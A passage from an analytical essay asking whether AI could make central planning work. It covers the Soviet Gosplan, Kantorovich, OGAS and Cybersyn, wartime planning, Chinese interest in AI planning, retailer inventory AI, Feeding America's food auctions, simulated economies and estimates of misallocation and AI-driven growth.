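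Early Soviet industrialization suited central planning unusually well. The leaders wanted a short list of products, such as steel, tractors and electricity, and foreign engineers already knew how to make them. The steelworks at Magnitogorsk, for example, was modeled on an American plant in Gary, Indiana. Planners could also raise output by moving people from farms to factories, even if they used those workers badly. These advantages shrank as the country caught up, because it then needed to make many more kinds of products, including ones nobody had made before.

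It is also uncertain how much of the growth came from planning. In *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2013), Cheremukhin and colleagues estimated that the tsarist economy would have reached a similar level of production by 1940 if its earlier trends had continued. Nobody can test whether they would have. But even setting aside the death toll, the estimate shows that high growth rates after 1928 are not enough to prove that Russia needed central planning to industrialise.

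### Kantorovich and the plywood trust

In 1938 a plywood trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young Leningrad mathematician, how to divide several kinds of log among eight peeling machines that worked at different speeds. In a smaller version of the problem, suppose machine 1 can peel 6 loads of birch or 6 of pine a day, machine 2 can peel 4 of birch or 2 of pine, and the trust needs equal amounts of both. If each machine peels equal amounts of both, the trust gets 4⅓ loads of each. If machine 2 peels only birch, and machine 1 spends five sixths of the day on pine and the rest on birch, the trust gets 5 loads of each, about 15 per cent more from the same machines.

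Kantorovich's general method became linear programming. In 1942 he finished a book that applied it to the whole economy, but Gosplan rejected it. Soviet doctrine held that only labour creates value, but his shadow prices also gave value to machines and land. One critic objected that the fascist Pareto had also talked about an optimum. The book appeared only in 1959, after Stalin's death. In 1975 Kantorovich shared the Nobel Prize in economics.

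The 17-year delay was political, since a factory could solve problems of this kind with pencil and paper. However, no computer of the 1940s or 1950s could have handled a plan for the whole economy. After 1959, planners used his methods for transport and individual industries, but they kept using material balances to plan the economy as a whole.

Managers also had reasons to avoid Kantorovich's methods. In a story he told, a railway-carriage works in Leningrad used his mathematics to cut metal sheets with less waste, and then missed its target for delivering scrap. Better software would not have helped the works, because the planner rewarded it for producing scrap.

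### Glushkov's network

Victor Glushkov's proposed network, later known as OGAS, would have connected a centre in Moscow to up to 200 centres in other cities and about 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. An early version of the plan would also have replaced cash with electronic payments. Glushkov put the cost at at least 20 billion roubles over fifteen years, and he expected the network to earn back several times as much.

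In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, had already made a similar proposal, to let civilian planners use military computers when the army did not need them. The army dismissed him from his post.

Glushkov had the support of senior leaders, but he needed the cooperation of ministries that would lose power if the network worked. The Central Statistical Administration already collected the country's economic data and wanted to keep doing so. Many economists preferred a cheaper reform that gave factories more freedom and bonuses tied to profit. When the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered OGAS in October 1970, finance minister Vasily Garbuzov opposed it. Glushkov later recalled that Garbuzov recommended starting with simpler tasks, such as controlling lights and music in henhouses, which he had seen computers do. The Politburo paid for separate computer centres but not for a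 national network, and the ministries then built systems that could not exchange data.

The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), attributes the failure mainly to this rivalry between institutions. That seems right as an explanation of why OGAS never got the money, but it might not have worked even with funding. Soviet computers were unreliable, telephone lines carried data badly, and a faster network would still have carried the same padded requests to Moscow. Because politics stopped the project, nobody found out how serious those problems were.

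### Cybersyn

Chile's Cybersyn had more modest aims. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an engineer in Salvador Allende's socialist government, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run the industries the state was taking over. Chile had very few computers, so factories sent their figures by telex to a single mainframe in Santiago. Each factory reported about ten daily measurements, including output, raw material stocks, energy use and the number of absent workers.

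The software compared each new figure with the pattern of earlier ones, to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. If a factory normally used 100 tonnes of coal a day, give or take 5, a reading of 80 would set off an alert but one of 96 would not. The alert went to the factory's manager first. Officials higher up would hear about it only if the manager had not solved the problem within an agreed time. Beer wanted this delay to protect the factory's independence.

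In October 1972, lorry owners went on strike and cut off supplies to much of the country. The government used the telex machines to find out which roads were open, where goods were short and which lorries were still running. Officials exchanged about 2,000 messages a day, and the government later claimed that about 200 lorries had kept essential supplies moving. The claim is hard to check, but ministers were impressed and took the project more seriously. People wrote and read the messages, so the strike showed the value of quick communication more than of planning by computer.

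By May 1973, Cybersyn covered about 27 per cent of nationalised firms, at least in part. Its operations room, with seven swivel chairs and screens on the walls, was only a prototype. The military coup of 11 September 1973 overthrew the government and ended the project.

quoththeraven, in *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?*, counts Cybersyn as a failure because shortages and black markets spread while it was running. But its designers had not given it the tools to prevent them. It did not set prices or decide who got which goods, while the government held down thousands of prices and printed money to cover its deficit. Opponents of Allende, including the United States government, were also trying to weaken the economy. Cybersyn had technical problems of its own, such as late data and managers who saw little use for the reports, but the coup ended it before anyone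 could tell whether its designers would have solved them.

### Planning for war

Britain and the United States relied heavily on central planning during the Second World War, and it helped them win. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944.

Under the first American method, military officers issued priority certificates that entitled a contractor to materials ahead of others. The method broke down because they gave the highest priority to more orders than the country had steel for, and the certificates lost their value. In 1943 the War Production Board replaced this system with the Controlled Materials Plan. Every three months, the Board divided the available steel, copper and aluminium among the armed forces and other agencies. Each then divided its share among its contractors and could not promise them more metal than it had.

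The Board could plan much of the war economy through just three metals because it left most other decisions to firms. Manufacturers still bought other parts, hired workers and earned profits, and they knew most goods' pre-war prices. Britain planned labour more directly. From 1942 the cabinet decided how many workers each service and industry could have. Rationing gave everybody a fair share of basic foods.

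Wartime planning shows that a central authority can redirect a large economy quickly without abolishing private firms. Such an authority can also remain accountable, since British voters removed Churchill's government in July 1945, before the war with Japan ended. But the planners were pursuing one overriding goal that most people shared and expected to be temporary. Officials can also count bombers more easily than they can judge whether families would prefer larger kitchens or shorter working hours.

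The economist Robert Higgs disputes that the war made Americans prosperous. He argues that official figures for the wartime boom mean little because the government was the main buyer and controlled prices, while civilians could not buy new cars and had trouble finding many other goods. His objection does not change the number of aircraft built, but it is a good reason not to treat wartime growth rates as evidence that planning would make consumers rich.

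### China's new interest in planning

China abandoned most Soviet-style planning after Deng Xiaoping came to power in 1978, and its economy then grew by an average of more than 9 per cent a year for three decades. Firms began to sell goods at market prices, though the state kept many large companies and most of the banks.

Some Chinese business people and academics now think data could make planning work. In a speech in November 2016, Jack Ma said that people had come to see the market economy as the best system over the past century, but that planning would grow over the next thirty years because data would reveal the market's invisible hand. In May 2017 he compared big data to X-rays and CT scans, which let doctors see inside patients they had previously had to judge from the outside. He added that he did not mean the planning of the Soviet Union or the early People's Republic of China.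 His company, Alibaba, matched buyers and sellers who set their own terms, so its data came from working markets.

The legal scholar Feng Xiang argued in the Washington Post in 2018 that AI might at last make a planned economy work if it allocated resources well and the country shared the gains fairly. According to an essay from the University at Buffalo, however, understanding basic human needs would not be enough for such a planner, because even the need for water involves trade-offs.

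According to Vesti.ru's summary, The Economist reported in August 2026 that Chinese economists, some linked to state planning, see AI as a cure for the shortages of the Soviet system. They expect it to match supply with demand as conditions change and to bring unprecedented prosperity. The summary also quotes Acemoglu, who agrees that AI could change the rules of the game but warns that it tends to concentrate data in a few hands. The summary gives no details of how the proposed system would get truthful figures from firms or decide whose wishes count.

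Other Chinese supporters focus more on automation than allocation. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, writes in *China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) that AI has encouraged a small group of Marxist economists. They believe the state can keep automating factories after profits fall too low to attract private investors. Varoufakis is unsure whether the state would share the gains or produce a new elite that lives off them.

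Chinese policy is far from these ideas. Five-year plans set broad aims, and officials pursue them with loans, subsidies and government orders, but firms still decide most of what they make and the market sets most prices. A policy from August 2025 aims to raise the use of AI devices and agents above 70 per cent by 2027, but this is a target for adopting technology, not a way to replace markets. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, asked local governments to be careful about the scale and speed of AI adoption in industries that employ many people.

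This looser kind of planning has admirers abroad. Petschow (2026), in *Braucht es einen Plan?*, describes the controversy in Germany after Oliver Blume, the head of Volkswagen, praised China's long-term industrial planning. China's success with electric cars is some evidence that a state can speed up the growth of an industry it has chosen. But many local governments chose the same industry and have kept weak carmakers in business with subsidies, as Kornai's work on rescues would predict.

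### Would better computers have saved Gosplan?

Divided Germany offers an unusually good comparison between planning and markets, because the two halves had similar incomes before the Second World War and shared a language and an industrial tradition. Most estimates put productivity in the planned East in 1990 at a third to a half of the Western level. Part of the gap had other causes. The Soviet Union dismantled many East German factories after the war, and millions of people, many of them young and skilled, left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. But these losses can hardly explain why the East did not catch up over the next three decades.

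The comparison is still limited to planning by a one-party state with weak computers. No country has planned its whole economy in peacetime with good computers, reliable data and a government that voters could remove. The Soviet record therefore cannot show that such a system would fail. But Soviet planners often failed to get honest reports, stop production that nobody wanted and respond to people they had harmed, even when the facts were available. Supporters of such a system need to explain how its planners would do these things.

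In the 1970s Gosplan began using a computer system for its planning calculations. It was still expanding the system in the 1980s, while growth continued to slow. The machines were far too weak to plan 12 million products, so this experience is poor evidence about what AI could do. But officials mainly used them to speed up the existing balances, with figures from the same factories and ministries as before.

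## Planning inside firms, food banks and simulated economies

Large companies already plan with good computers and detailed data, which Gosplan never had. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued that this proves large-scale planning can work. Managers and software decide where Walmart's goods go, and its shops do not buy them from its warehouses. Phillips and Rozworski compared the company's size to the economy of Sweden or Switzerland, and concluded that if Walmart and Amazon can plan on that scale for profit, a democratic society could do it to meet people's needs.

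Comparing Walmart's sales with Sweden's national income overstates Walmart's size. Walmart sold about $480 billion of goods a year when the comparison was made, close to Sweden's national income, but about three quarters of that money paid for goods bought from other companies. National income counts only the value that producers add, and by that measure Walmart was roughly a quarter of the size of Sweden. That is still a very large organisation, and inside it plans do take the place of buying and selling.

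Phillips and Rozworski also describe a retailer that tried the opposite. In 2008 Eddie Lampert, the chairman of Sears, split the company into more than thirty units that had to compete with one another. The units fought over advertising space, and the appliance unit promoted outside brands because Sears's own brand charged it a fee. Sears went bankrupt in 2018. It had been losing customers for years and spent little on its shops, so the internal market may not have been the main cause.

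### Why firms exist

The economist Ronald Coase explained in "The Nature of the Firm" (1937) why planned organisations exist inside a market economy. Using a market has costs because people have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each deal. An employer can avoid many of these costs by hiring people and telling them what to do. But managers make more mistakes as a firm grows, so a firm expands only until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying in the market.

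Better computers don't necessarily lead to bigger firms, because they can make it cheaper to buy from other firms as well as to manage production in-house. Suppose a bicycle maker can produce a saddle for £20 plus £4 of management, or buy one for £19 plus £3 spent on finding a supplier and negotiating. It buys, because buying costs £22 and making costs £24. If AI cuts the management cost to £1, making the saddle becomes cheaper, at £21. If AI also cuts the cost of finding a supplier and negotiating to £1, buying is cheaper again, at £20. Coase wrote that most inventions change both kinds of cost.

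On this theory, Walmart's existence shows that planning is cheaper than trading for some transactions, and its purchases from thousands of suppliers suggest that trading is cheaper for others. But a firm's boundary is only a rough guide to which is cheaper, since firms also merge to gain power over prices, and competition law stops some mergers that would save money.

### From a company to a country

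When Walmart chooses between road and rail, it can compare what hauliers and railways charge, and look up the prices of diesel, land and lorries. A planner that owned all of these would have no such prices. Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, concluded in 1962 that a single firm that owned everything could not calculate, for the same reason that a socialist state could not. His conclusion goes too far if a planner can find scarcity values in the ways Lange and Kantorovich described. But Walmart's success is no evidence that those methods would work for a whole economy, because Walmart has never had to rely on them.

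Companies can also go bankrupt, so the survivors give a skewed picture. If a hundred retailers planned centrally and ninety failed, anyone who looked only at the remaining ten would think central planning was very effective. When Sears closed shops, its customers could go elsewhere the next day. A country with one planner would have no rival to take over if its planner failed, and it could not learn from a hundred attempts at once.

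A company's goal is also much simpler than a national planner's. Walmart can judge a new ordering system by whether profits rise, while a planner has to weigh hospital beds against shorter working hours and cleaner rivers. Shoppers and workers who dislike Walmart's decisions can leave, which limits how far it can pursue profit at their expense.

Phillips and Rozworski know that Walmart buys and sells in markets. Their evidence is strongest for what happens inside the company, between buying and selling. It shows that one organisation can move a huge number of goods without its parts trading with each other, which supports the claims about computation and, to some extent, those about data.

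### How a large retailer plans its stock

Retail headquarters began taking decisions away from shops long before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The system relied on forecasts of customer numbers. From 1987 Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite, and by 1991 its software was generating orders for each shop and sharing live sales data with suppliers.

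The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig link this shift to information technology, and cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in it grow larger. Better planning probably explains part of the change, but large chains can also demand lower prices from suppliers, and the national figures do not separate the two effects.

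Amazon's researchers have published more detail about how such planning works. In the simplest version, a program decides each week how many units of a product to order, based on expected demand, selling price, purchase cost and the supplier's delivery time. But products share warehouses, so they can't all be planned separately. Planning them all in one calculation would be too slow, so the researchers put an internal price on storage.

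Suppose a warehouse has space for 100 items. When storage is free, the kettle program and the toaster program each request 60 spaces. Each £1 charged per space reduces the kettle program's request by 5 and the toaster program's by 15. At £1 they request 55 and 45, which fits. Nobody pays this charge, which is called a shadow price, but it makes each program's requests reflect the other stock they would displace.

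Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, trained one AI system to order stock and another, the coordinator, to forecast the storage prices needed to keep stock within storage limits. They tested the pair on past data for 250,000 products from May 2022 to May 2023, with 100 randomly generated sets of limits. They compared it with a rule that tops up each product to a target level, with storage prices from a standard method. The reward is sales income minus the cost of stock, with later amounts counting for less, on a scale where the top-up rule with free storage scores 100.

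| Ordering method | Average excess over storage limit | Weeks more than 10% over | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up rule, free storage | 26.5% | 38.7% | 100.0 |
| Top-up rule, standard storage prices | 5.3% | 17.6% | 99.1 |
| AI ordering, free storage | 31.4% | 42.2% | 102.1 |
| AI ordering, AI storage prices | 2.4% | 10.7% | 100.7 |

The AI systems earned more and broke the limits less often. Even the best method exceeded the limits by more than 10 per cent in about one week in nine, partly because many of them were much tighter than Amazon's real ones.

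These internal prices work because most other prices come from outside the company. Eisenach and colleagues take selling prices and purchase costs as given, and note that a company this short of space would in practice build more. Amazon can decide whether a new warehouse is worthwhile by comparing the internal storage price with what builders and landowners charge.

Even Amazon divides its planning among several programs. In *Consensus Planning with Primal, Dual, and Proximal Agents*, Maggiar and Mahoney (2024) describe a way to coordinate separate planning systems that share resources, including large ones that engineers cannot easily rewrite. In the basic version, a coordinator sends each system a proposed plan and a set of prices, each system calculates its own best plan in response, and the coordinator adjusts the prices and repeats the process. This is close to Lange's procedure, with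 software in place of the factory managers. Amazon is also partly a market, since independent sellers supply about 60 per cent of the units it sells and set their own prices.

Planning becomes harder when it involves other companies. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026), in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, study how an unnamed retailer could extend this method to its suppliers. They note that a company's own units are "forced to participate", whereas a supplier can refuse and may misreport its costs. In their example, a retailer wants 40 units delivered to one warehouse and 60 to another, which costs the retailer $220 in transport and the supplier $610. If the supplier delivers 10 and 90 instead, the retailer's costs rise to $250 but the supplier's fall to $460, so together they save $120.

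The retailer can offer the second plan if the supplier pays it $30, to cover the retailer's extra cost, plus a fee. With a fee of $50, the supplier gains $70 and accepts. With a fee of $130, it would lose $10, so it refuses. The retailer learns something from the answer about the supplier's costs, which it can't see. A national planner that could order the supplier to comply would avoid the negotiation, but it wouldn't have the supplier's acceptance as evidence that the second plan was better for both.

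### How American food banks came to bid for food

Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, switched from central allocation to prices with the help of the economist Canice Prendergast. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the earlier system. If a company offered a lorryload of tinned fruit, Feeding America would offer it to the food bank at the front of a queue. Food banks moved forward if they had received little food relative to the number of poor people in their area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept the load and had to pay for transport. If it refused, the load still counted as food received.

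This system almost perfectly achieved its aim of distributing food in proportion to need. A food bank with 1 per cent more need received 1.01 per cent more food by weight. But only about a quarter of the food banks' supplies came through Feeding America, which knew little about the other three quarters. It offered potatoes to Idaho when the warehouse there was already full of them. According to Works in Progress' *How market design can feed the poor*, it also sent five-gallon buckets of pickles to well-stocked warehouses in Alaska. Feeding America approached one food bank at a time, so food could spoil before anybody took it.

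In 2004 a committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and University of Chicago academics began looking for a better method. Several directors distrusted markets, which they associated with the poverty they were trying to relieve. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in Michigan, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors worried most that large food banks with more money and staff would outbid small ones.

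The committee's answer was an artificial currency of "shares", which food banks could spend only on food from Feeding America. The new system started in July 2005 and worked as follows.

1. Each food bank received a starting budget of shares in proportion to the need in its area.
2. Twice a day from Monday to Friday, food banks sent in secret bids for lorryloads of food. The highest bidder won and paid what it had bid.
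3. Every night Feeding America shared out the day's spending among all the food banks, again according to need. If they had spent 10,000 shares, a food bank with 1 per cent of the national need got 100 back.
4. When the supply of food grew, Feeding America issued more shares so that prices stayed roughly stable.

Small food banks could borrow shares without interest, or bid jointly and split a load. A food bank could also sell food it didn't need and keep the shares. Bids could be negative for loads that nobody wanted, so a food bank could earn up to 2,000 shares for taking one away.

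The bids showed that a pound of one food could be worth far more than a pound of another, whereas under the queue every pound had counted the same. Cereal, pasta and nappies cost more than three times as much as the median product, and fresh produce cost less than a tenth as much. A food bank could get about 49 pounds of produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Produce was cheap because food banks already had so much of it from other donors that more was worth almost nothing to them, not because poor families disliked vegetables.

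Food banks also made very different choices. Those with good supplies of their own bought small amounts of expensive food and left some shares unspent. That lowered prices for the others, which got 66 per cent more of the cheap food and 10 per cent more of the expensive food than under the old system. Much of the benefit came from temporary changes in what each food bank needed. When Prendergast looked at purchases over two months instead of several years, the differences between food banks were much larger, because a food bank that needed rice in March might have plenty in June. Hayek thought a central authority would miss such temporary local circumstances.

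In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Food banks also collected food from closer by, which saved another $16 million. Small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, though a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of that would have happened anyway. Arnold became one of the system's keenest users, and the committee set up to hear complaints of unfairness had never met by the time of the 2017 article.

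Prices therefore helped a great deal even though no food bank could turn its shares into private profit. The food banks wanted to feed more people, and overpaying for pasta left them with fewer shares for rice, so they had a reason to bid carefully. A central authority set each food bank's budget, which let it act on its strong views about fairness without having to know who was short of cereal.

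The result counts against the view that useful prices need profit-seeking owners, but it does not refute Mises, whose argument was about capital goods. Feeding America distributes food that already exists, most of it from private companies, and never has to choose between building a cannery and a bakery. Its conditions are also unusually favourable, because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day and a food bank that loses an auction can soon try again. Prendergast advises against reading the story as "a victory for markets per se".

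Prendergast found that Feeding America could have improved on its queue while still allocating food centrally, by giving some food banks smaller amounts of better food, but the gain would have been much smaller than the one from auctions. That comparison assumes the charity had only the information it had in 2005. An AI could now ask every food bank each morning what is in its warehouse. If the food were free, however, food banks would have a reason to exaggerate their needs, as factory managers do.

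### Simulated economies

Researchers can run a planner and a market in the same artificial economy, which is impossible in a real country. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that does this with 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner receives demand figures with an average error of 3.3 per cent, calculates the necessary production from an input-output table and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. The program then adds up eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution, corruption and violations of rights, using 25 random sets of weights.

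Across ten simulated economies, the planner's average loss was 0.102 and the market's was 0.307. A second market with extra reserves and steadier prices had an average loss of 0.268. The planner still did better when a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, while the ordinary market left 78 per cent unmet.

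The market could hardly have won. The program assigns each firm to an industry at random, and with 140 firms and 150 industries, the expected number of industries without a firm is

150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59

In the economy that Fernández Salguero checked, 61 industries (40.7 per cent) had no firms. No firm may enter an empty industry, however high the price rises. In a real market, a town with no baker and very expensive bread would soon attract one. But the planner can set production in every industry without first building a factory.

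The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so the score would stay at zero even if a real planner with the same powers forced people to work or punished them for complaining. It wrongly counts all the coal that the planner's mines produce as available to the public, including the coal that steelworks use up. Fernández Salguero ran 100 more artificial economies and the planner won every time, but all of them had these flaws. The paper therefore concludes that the program is a useful prototype but does not show that planning is better.

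Other simulations give a planner much less to do. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to simulate 100 workers, drawing their skills, jobs and ages from American census data. The workers chose how many hours to work, and an AI planner set income tax rates and divided the revenue equally. Its taxes raised the study's measure of welfare by 93 per cent compared with actual American rates. Taxes set by a standard economic formula, adjusted by trial and error, raised it by 114 per cent.

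Most of that gain probably reflects how the researchers defined welfare. They weighted each worker by the inverse of income, so somebody earning $20,000 counted five times as much as somebody earning $100,000, and a planner could score well by redistributing. The planner also never decided what to produce. A more useful finding is that the planner did better when it changed taxes less often. It reached 62 per cent of the best possible welfare when it changed them every 8 steps, and 90 per cent when it waited 128 steps. Workers needed about 120 steps to adjust, so a faster planner evaluated its taxes before their effects had appeared. In a version with three workers and elections, two of them kept voting each other into power, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off.

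The quality of a simulated market also depends on how its traders behave. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 AI agents into a model of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked, shopped and ran some of the businesses. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose to 4.62 times its earlier level, but wages rose only 3 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The agents changed only about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 menu prices. In a separate experiment, 20 agents received 5,000 rupees each, and after 13 days they still had about 97 per cent of the money.

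The town had no planner, so the study doesn't test planning. It does show how easily a researcher could set up a comparison that unfairly favours a planner. A market whose sellers almost never change their prices lacks the price adjustment that Hayek admired, and a simple planner might do better. The results also depended on the AI model behind the agents. When Regmi and colleagues switched models, the median agent's wealth fell by 23 per cent.

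### What a fair test would need

In a fair simulation, the planner and the firms would face the same physical limits. Both would need coal to make steel, and both would have to pay for a new factory and wait for it to open. Neither would start with accurate data about the economy. The planner would rely on reports from managers who might lie, and firms would learn from prices and their own sales. The program would calculate corruption and rights violations from what each system did, using the same rules for both.

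The test should also separate planning from other policies. In the fuel crisis, only the planner had a rule that protected essential goods, but a government can keep emergency stocks in a market economy too. Suppose four simulations gave these invented losses.

| | With protection for essential goods | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Market | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The loss is 0.18 lower with the protected planner than with the unprotected market, but 0.15 of that difference comes from the protection and 0.03 from planning.

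Fernández Salguero recommends that independent teams design some of the test economies after the competing programs are final, and that researchers use real data on industries and households. The simulations would also have to run for a long time. In the Pokhara model, the ranking of agents from richest to poorest hardly changed in two weeks, with a correlation of 0.96 between the start and the end, but the correlation fell to 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks. Tests of planning would need to run even longer, because new products and worn-out machines take years to affect an economy.

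Simulated shoppers' preferences come only from their programmers or training data, so researchers would need trials with real people as well. A network of hospitals or food banks could let an AI assign supplies in some randomly chosen regions and hold auctions with artificial money in the others. After a year or two, the network could compare shortages, waste and the hours staff spent on ordering. Feeding America changed its whole network at once, so it could not make this comparison.

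## What abundance requires

A country that wastes nothing can still be poor, so planning would not necessarily bring abundance even if a fair test showed that a planner wastes less than a market. Whether it did would depend on how much people now lose through waste and on what they mean by abundance.

### Three meanings of abundance

"Abundance" can mean that everybody has enough for their needs, that everybody can have plenty of most goods, or that nothing is scarce. If nothing were scarce, nobody would have to give up one thing to get another, so the opportunity cost of everything would be zero.

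| | Enough for everyone's needs | Plenty for everyone | No scarcity at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Yes, the world already grows enough | Probably | No, farmland has other uses |
| Housing in a wanted place | Yes, if any sound home will do | Only with smaller or taller homes | No |
| Energy | Yes | Probably | No |
| Personal attention | Yes, for basic care | From AI, but not from a chosen person | No, a day has 24 hours |
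| Status | Yes, if it means basic respect | No | No |

Robots could build everyone a good flat, but there wouldn't be room for everyone who wants to live beside the same park. An AI tutor can help a child all day, but her grandmother still has to divide her time among her grandchildren. High rank is also limited, since only ten people in a hundred can be in the top ten. Ending all scarcity is therefore impossible, but plenty of most goods is a reasonable hope.

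### What better allocation could add

Two hypothetical firms use the same methods, so each makes 10√K goods a day with K machines. One has political friends and cheap loans, and owns 49 machines, while the other owns one. Together they make 70 + 10 = 80 goods a day. With 25 machines each they would make 100, a gain of 25 per cent without any new machine or invention.

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, estimated how much factories lose in this way. In their model, a firm with better methods grows and cuts its prices until it earns the same revenue per unit of labour and capital as its rivals. They therefore took differences in this revenue within an industry as signs that subsidies, taxes or other distortions kept firms at the wrong size. They estimated that if China and India had allocated labour and capital as well as the United States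 did, the same inputs would have produced 30 to 50 per cent more manufacturing output in China and 40 to 60 per cent more in India. Removing the differences completely would have added 86 to 115 per cent in China, 100 to 128 per cent in India and 30 to 43 per cent in the United States.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In a simple case of the model, the gain from removing all the differences is roughly

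σ × V / 2

where V is the variance of the logarithm of revenue per unit of input, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. If half the firms earn about 20 per cent more than average and half about 20 per cent less, V is 0.04. The gain is then 6 per cent when σ is 3, and 10 per cent when σ is 5. With the same change in σ, Hsieh and Klenow's estimate for China in 2005 rises from 87 to 184 per cent. They also admitted that their calculation makes no allowance for errors in the data or the model.

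*Misallocation Measures* (Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson, 2018) showed that the method works only under one special set of assumptions about demand and costs. The paper tested these assumptions with separate data on prices and quantities, and they failed in all 11 American product markets it covered. A bakery beside a busy station may earn more per worker than its rivals because its ovens are always full, yet one more worker there might add no more bread than anywhere else. The method would count the difference in earnings as waste. However, *The Sources of Capital Misallocation* (David and Venkateswaran, 2019) found that uncertainty and the cost of adjusting capital, such as moving machines, explain only a modest part of the differences among Chinese manufacturers.

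Ecuador's government awarded some building contracts by lottery, which allowed a more direct measure of misallocation. *Misallocation in Firm Production* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2026) uses the lottery to estimate how much extra output about 9,000 firms got from extra inputs when they won. The return on extra inputs was similar across firms, and the estimated loss from misallocation was only 1.6 per cent. When the researchers instead assumed that doubling any firm's inputs would double its output, the same data implied a loss of 66 per cent. The 1.6 per cent estimate covers one industry in one country and is not very precise, but it suggests that the usual method can greatly exaggerate the waste.

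Better allocation raises output once, while better technology can keep raising it. The table converts one-off gains into years of ordinary growth.

| One-off gain from better allocation | Time to gain as much from growth of 2% a year |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 10 months |
| 30% | 13 years |
| 50% | 20 years |
| 100% | 35 years |

A planner may not be the best way to get twenty years of growth. Hsieh and Klenow's benchmark, the United States, is a market economy. They estimated that China's allocation improved by about 2 per cent a year between 1998 and 2005, while its manufacturing changed from mainly state-run to mainly private. State-owned plants earned 41 per cent less per unit of input than private ones, which is consistent with subsidies keeping them open. These findings show that a country can allocate better without more planning, though they don't prove that privatisation caused China's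 improvement.

The total gain from planning could be larger than these studies suggest, because comparisons of revenue between factories miss most of the other gains a planner might find. Parson would have his imaginary AI, Max, correct the prices of water and farm products and raise the pay of teachers and nurses, whose work benefits people who don't pay for it. Max would also stop firms from wasting effort on gaining monopoly power.

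Some of what looks like waste may also be needed for discovery. *An analytical model of Disequilibrium and decentralized productive Exploration* (2026) treats unequal returns partly as a result of many firms trying different opportunities, which looks inefficient at any one moment. A planner who moved every machine to the best use known so far would end some of those trials. If this raised output by 50 per cent but cut growth from 2 to 1 per cent a year, after about 41 years the country would be poorer than it would have been without the change.

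### What automation could add

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Among those collected in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI adds about 0.12 per cent a year for ten years, while Korinek and Suh have a scenario in which full automation takes twenty years and growth reaches 18 per cent a year. At that rate, output rises by half in about two and a half years, so even Hsieh and Klenow's larger figures would soon be small by comparison.

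Most economists expect growth much closer to today's rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist predicted American growth of 2.5 per cent a year up to 2050, or 3.5 per cent if AI advances rapidly. The faster rate would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than the slower rate would. If these economists are right, better allocation could matter about as much as rapid AI. The survey ended in February 2026, so it doesn't reflect AI progress since then.

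Automation helps only as much as the slowest remaining step allows. If a house costs £40,000 in design and paperwork and £160,000 in materials and physical work, an AI that does all the design and paperwork for free cuts the cost by only a fifth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that such weak links will slow growth. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could still accelerate without limit if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

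Physical work may be what limits abundance most. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines when such work would keep people in demand. If computing power stays limited, people keep some jobs as long as using machines for them is too expensive. If computing power grows without limit, people keep a lasting role only if there is some essential physical task that machines can never do at any cost. It seems unlikely that bricklaying or nursing is such a task, so under this theory human workers are better protected in the near future than in the distant future.

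Factories already use millions of robots, mostly for repetitive jobs such as welding, but other physical work has changed less. *Could AI enable successful socialism* (Jackson, 2026) quotes a surgeon who says robotic surgery makes up perhaps 5 per cent of operations worldwide, although cheaper machines are arriving. Surgeons still control most of these robots, so even that 5 per cent is mainly better equipment, not automation. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario for 2030 in which, among other advances, robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

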